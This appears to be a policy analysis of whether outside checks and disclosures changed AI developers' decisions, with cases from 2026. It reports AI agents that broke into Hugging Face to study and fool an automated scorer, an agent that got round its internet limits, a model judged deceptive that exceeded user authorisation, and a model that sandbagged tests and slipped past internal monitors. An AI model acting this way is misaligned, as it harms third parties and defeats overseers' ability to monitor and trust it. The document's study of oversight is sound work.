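Hugging Face knew about the break-in before OpenAI did. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI to its own agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had.

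The incident itself clearly changed OpenAI's decisions. Immediately afterwards, the company stopped its frontier models from doing research work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the later slowdown to both the incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. It also extended its monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. These measures cost OpenAI time and money.

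The effect of publicity is less certain. OpenAI's alert came from activity in its own systems, so it would probably have discovered and contained the agents even if Hugging Face had said nothing. But publicity may have influenced OpenAI's response. In early July, when agents had already misused its systems but no outsider knew, OpenAI paused some evaluations, fixed the flaws it understood and resumed testing within days. After the public break-in, it slowed its research for weeks.

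The comparison is imperfect because the second incident was much more serious and had an outside victim. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also explains that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI may have needed the attack more to show it what the earlier signs meant than to embarrass it into acting.

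Another incident, on 20 September, suggests that OpenAI could by then act without outsiders exposing a problem first. An agent in training got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors noticed after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and disclosed the incident itself. But OpenAI was still under public pressure, as regulators and journalists were already watching it closely.

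OpenAI had said in August that, for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If the September alert was one of these, stopping the run took much longer than the rule allowed. Outsiders can ask about this only because OpenAI published the rule and the approximate times.

### What the outside investigation could change

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had added. The investigators could explain much of what the agents had done, but they could not judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, because the effectiveness of its safeguards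 and its plans for repairs were outside the scope.

There is no good evidence that the METR and Redwood investigation caused OpenAI's pause. Their report came out eight days after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI may have heard some of the findings earlier, since the investigators shared drafts and returned twice, but its explanation of the pause does not mention them. An August report by AISI about agents that misbehaved during AISI's own cyber tests may also have influenced the decision, but OpenAI doesn't cite that either.

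The investigation did change what outsiders know. OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's later report also describes this focus on the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues say their work partly informed it. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report left out the instructions it gave the agents, but the outside report summarises them.

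The investigators also got OpenAI to share more evidence. The original plan was for two days on site with a selected set of about 285 transcripts. The limited data left gaps in early versions of the report, so OpenAI invited the team back and eventually provided about 1,300 transcripts. This passes the test, because OpenAI probably would not have supplied the extra data if the investigators had not identified the gaps. But this decision was about the investigation, not about how OpenAI develops models.

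Even with more data, the team was unusually dependent on OpenAI. It could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack. It used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although some of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators checked samples by hand, but could not rule out that Sol's analysis was misleading.

METR wants later investigations to go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the causes. Findings about the countermeasures would be much more likely to change a developer's decisions than an account of the attack.

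An outside warning before July seems to have had little effect. In a May risk report that covered OpenAI, METR judged that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. Yet OpenAI's monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI now says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI may have had too little time to act on METR's report, but it extended its monitoring only after the attack.

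### A release that OpenAI cancelled by itself

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in the company's own tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

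The GPT-6.1 case is good evidence that a developer's own safety tests can stop a release, but weak evidence for outside validation. Outsiders can't tell how badly the model failed or whether OpenAI would apply the same bar if a competitor had just released a better one. The delays to GPT-6 Astra in August also followed OpenAI's internal evaluations (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), so they support the same conclusion.

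AISI's finding about GPT-6 Astra may have contributed to the cancellation, since it concerned the same tendency to exceed instructions. AISI published it on the day The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation, but OpenAI could have known of it earlier. However, OpenAI credits its own tests, and no public evidence links AISI's work to the decision. Public anger over the Hugging Face attack could also have made OpenAI stricter. In that case, disclosure would have helped indirectly, by making another failure more embarrassing.

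### Late cards and unwelcome facts

Some disclosures, or missing ones, have had few consequences for developers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until about three weeks later. Critics complained about the delay and then about how little the card contained. In August, 60 British legislators accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had described the first release as experimental, replied that it was keeping its commitments.

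Fortune (2025) notes that OpenAI was also criticised that spring over late or missing cards. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies used a label to argue that a disclosure duty did not yet apply, and no outside body could overrule them because there was no common standard. Neither seems to have lost customers, contracts or money as a result. A standard could remove this excuse by tying the deadline to the day people outside the company can first use the model, whatever the company calls the release.

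A timely disclosure in 2026 also had no visible consequence. On the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

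OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this finding, and it also reported that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But it published the finding too late to influence the release. If it had done so two weeks earlier, evaluators and customers could at least have asked what would replace the weaker monitoring.

### Changing the rule

A developer can also avoid a published rule by rewriting it. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

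Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would carry on and set the pace, and the world might be no safer. BP had faced a similar problem in Angola, where its rivals did not match its disclosures.

The critics' case is also strong. A company is most tempted to cut corners when a competitor is close behind, so a pledge that applies only when the company is well ahead does not apply when it is most needed. Several developers release comparable models within weeks of each other, so that condition may rarely be met. If Anthropic can drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, customers and governments have less reason to rely on its other promises.

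Version 3.0 loosened Anthropic's commitments but also introduced regular risk reports, and METR's reviews of those reports have revealed weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning. A transparency index could have recorded the change as progress because Anthropic was publishing more.

Anthropic later paused some of its own training after incidents involving its models, although it no longer had a pledge that clearly required this (Fortune, 2026). The newsletter Transformer had been too pessimistic in titling its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were solid enough for it not to slow down. The companies' behaviour that summer followed their incidents more closely than their published rules.

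### Who acted on what they learned

If disclosure works mainly through other people's reactions, some customers, insurers, investors or officials should have acted because of it. So far, nearly all the examples involve officials. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the clearest because it followed public disclosures by Hugging Face and OpenAI. It shows that disclosure can prompt officials to act, but the case has not yet forced OpenAI to do anything.

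The effect on legislation is less clear. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* covers both the investigation and the progress of SB 813, California's bill on independent assessment. The legislature had been considering versions of that bill since 2025, so the investigation can't have prompted it, though some legislators may have voted for it because of the attack. OpenAI changed its mind about California's safety law soon after the incident became public, which is better evidence of influence.

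As with customers and insurers, there seems to be no public evidence that an investor withheld money or demanded a safety change because of a system card or an outside assessment. Investors should care about incidents that could lead to lawsuits or delays, especially since Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings. Some customers, insurers or investors may have acted privately. For example, a bank that decides against a model after reading its system card has no reason to announce it.

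Disclosures also reach rival developers. After OpenAI described its new system for alerting staff to dangerous agent behaviour, Anthropic said it had built a similar tool. Anthropic could have copied the idea, or it may have developed it independently in response to its own incidents. If competitors learn from each other's reports, disclosure could improve safety even if customers don't read them.

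### Corrections that leave no trace

The public record probably misses some of the best results. If an AISI tester finds a flaw and the developer fixes it within days, the fix may never be made public, and nobody can count the attacks it prevented. Given how often AISI finds vulnerabilities, companies have probably fixed many more than they have described. A developer's managers might also never propose a risky release because they know an outsider would object.

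But the unpublished cases could equally include findings that developers ignored. Companies get good publicity for announcing a quick repair, but not for announcing that they overruled a tester. The published cases therefore probably overstate how often developers listen, even though they also leave out some repairs. Employees could correct the record, but they may be reluctant to after the dismissals at OpenAI.

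A standard could make it easier to measure the effect of validation. Before the tests begin, Larkfield could give its validator a sealed statement of its planned release date, its safeguards and the faults it already knows about. A year later, the validator could publish how many of these plans changed and which findings were new to the company, without describing any flaw that an attacker could use. This would distinguish decisions that changed after the tests began from those Larkfield had already made.

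Until developers keep such records, the cases below are the best available evidence.

| Finding or disclosure | Who learned of it | Decision | What else could explain it | Changed by disclosure or an outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo advised against deploying an early Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, then the public | Anthropic released a later version | Anthropic's own tests had found similar problems | Probably not |
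| CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI, then the public | OpenAI fixed them | OpenAI might have found them later | Yes, for the repair |
| AISI saw GPT-6 Astra exceed its instructions in simulations | OpenAI at an unknown date; the public after release | OpenAI released the model | OpenAI's own tests were favourable | No |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then the public and OpenAI | OpenAI paused some training and extended its monitoring | The harm itself; Astra's cyber capabilities | Unclear for exposure |
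| METR and Redwood investigated the attack | OpenAI, then the public | OpenAI shared more data and drew on the work in its report | OpenAI was also investigating | Yes, for the evidence; not shown for the pause |
| OpenAI's tests found GPT-6.1 Astra deceptive | OpenAI, then the public | OpenAI cancelled the release | Public pressure after earlier incidents | Not shown |
| Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came late | Critics and legislators | Google defended its approach | Google considered the first release experimental | No |
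| Anthropic had published a pledge to pause | The public | Anthropic dropped the pledge | Competition with other developers | No; the published rule did not hold |
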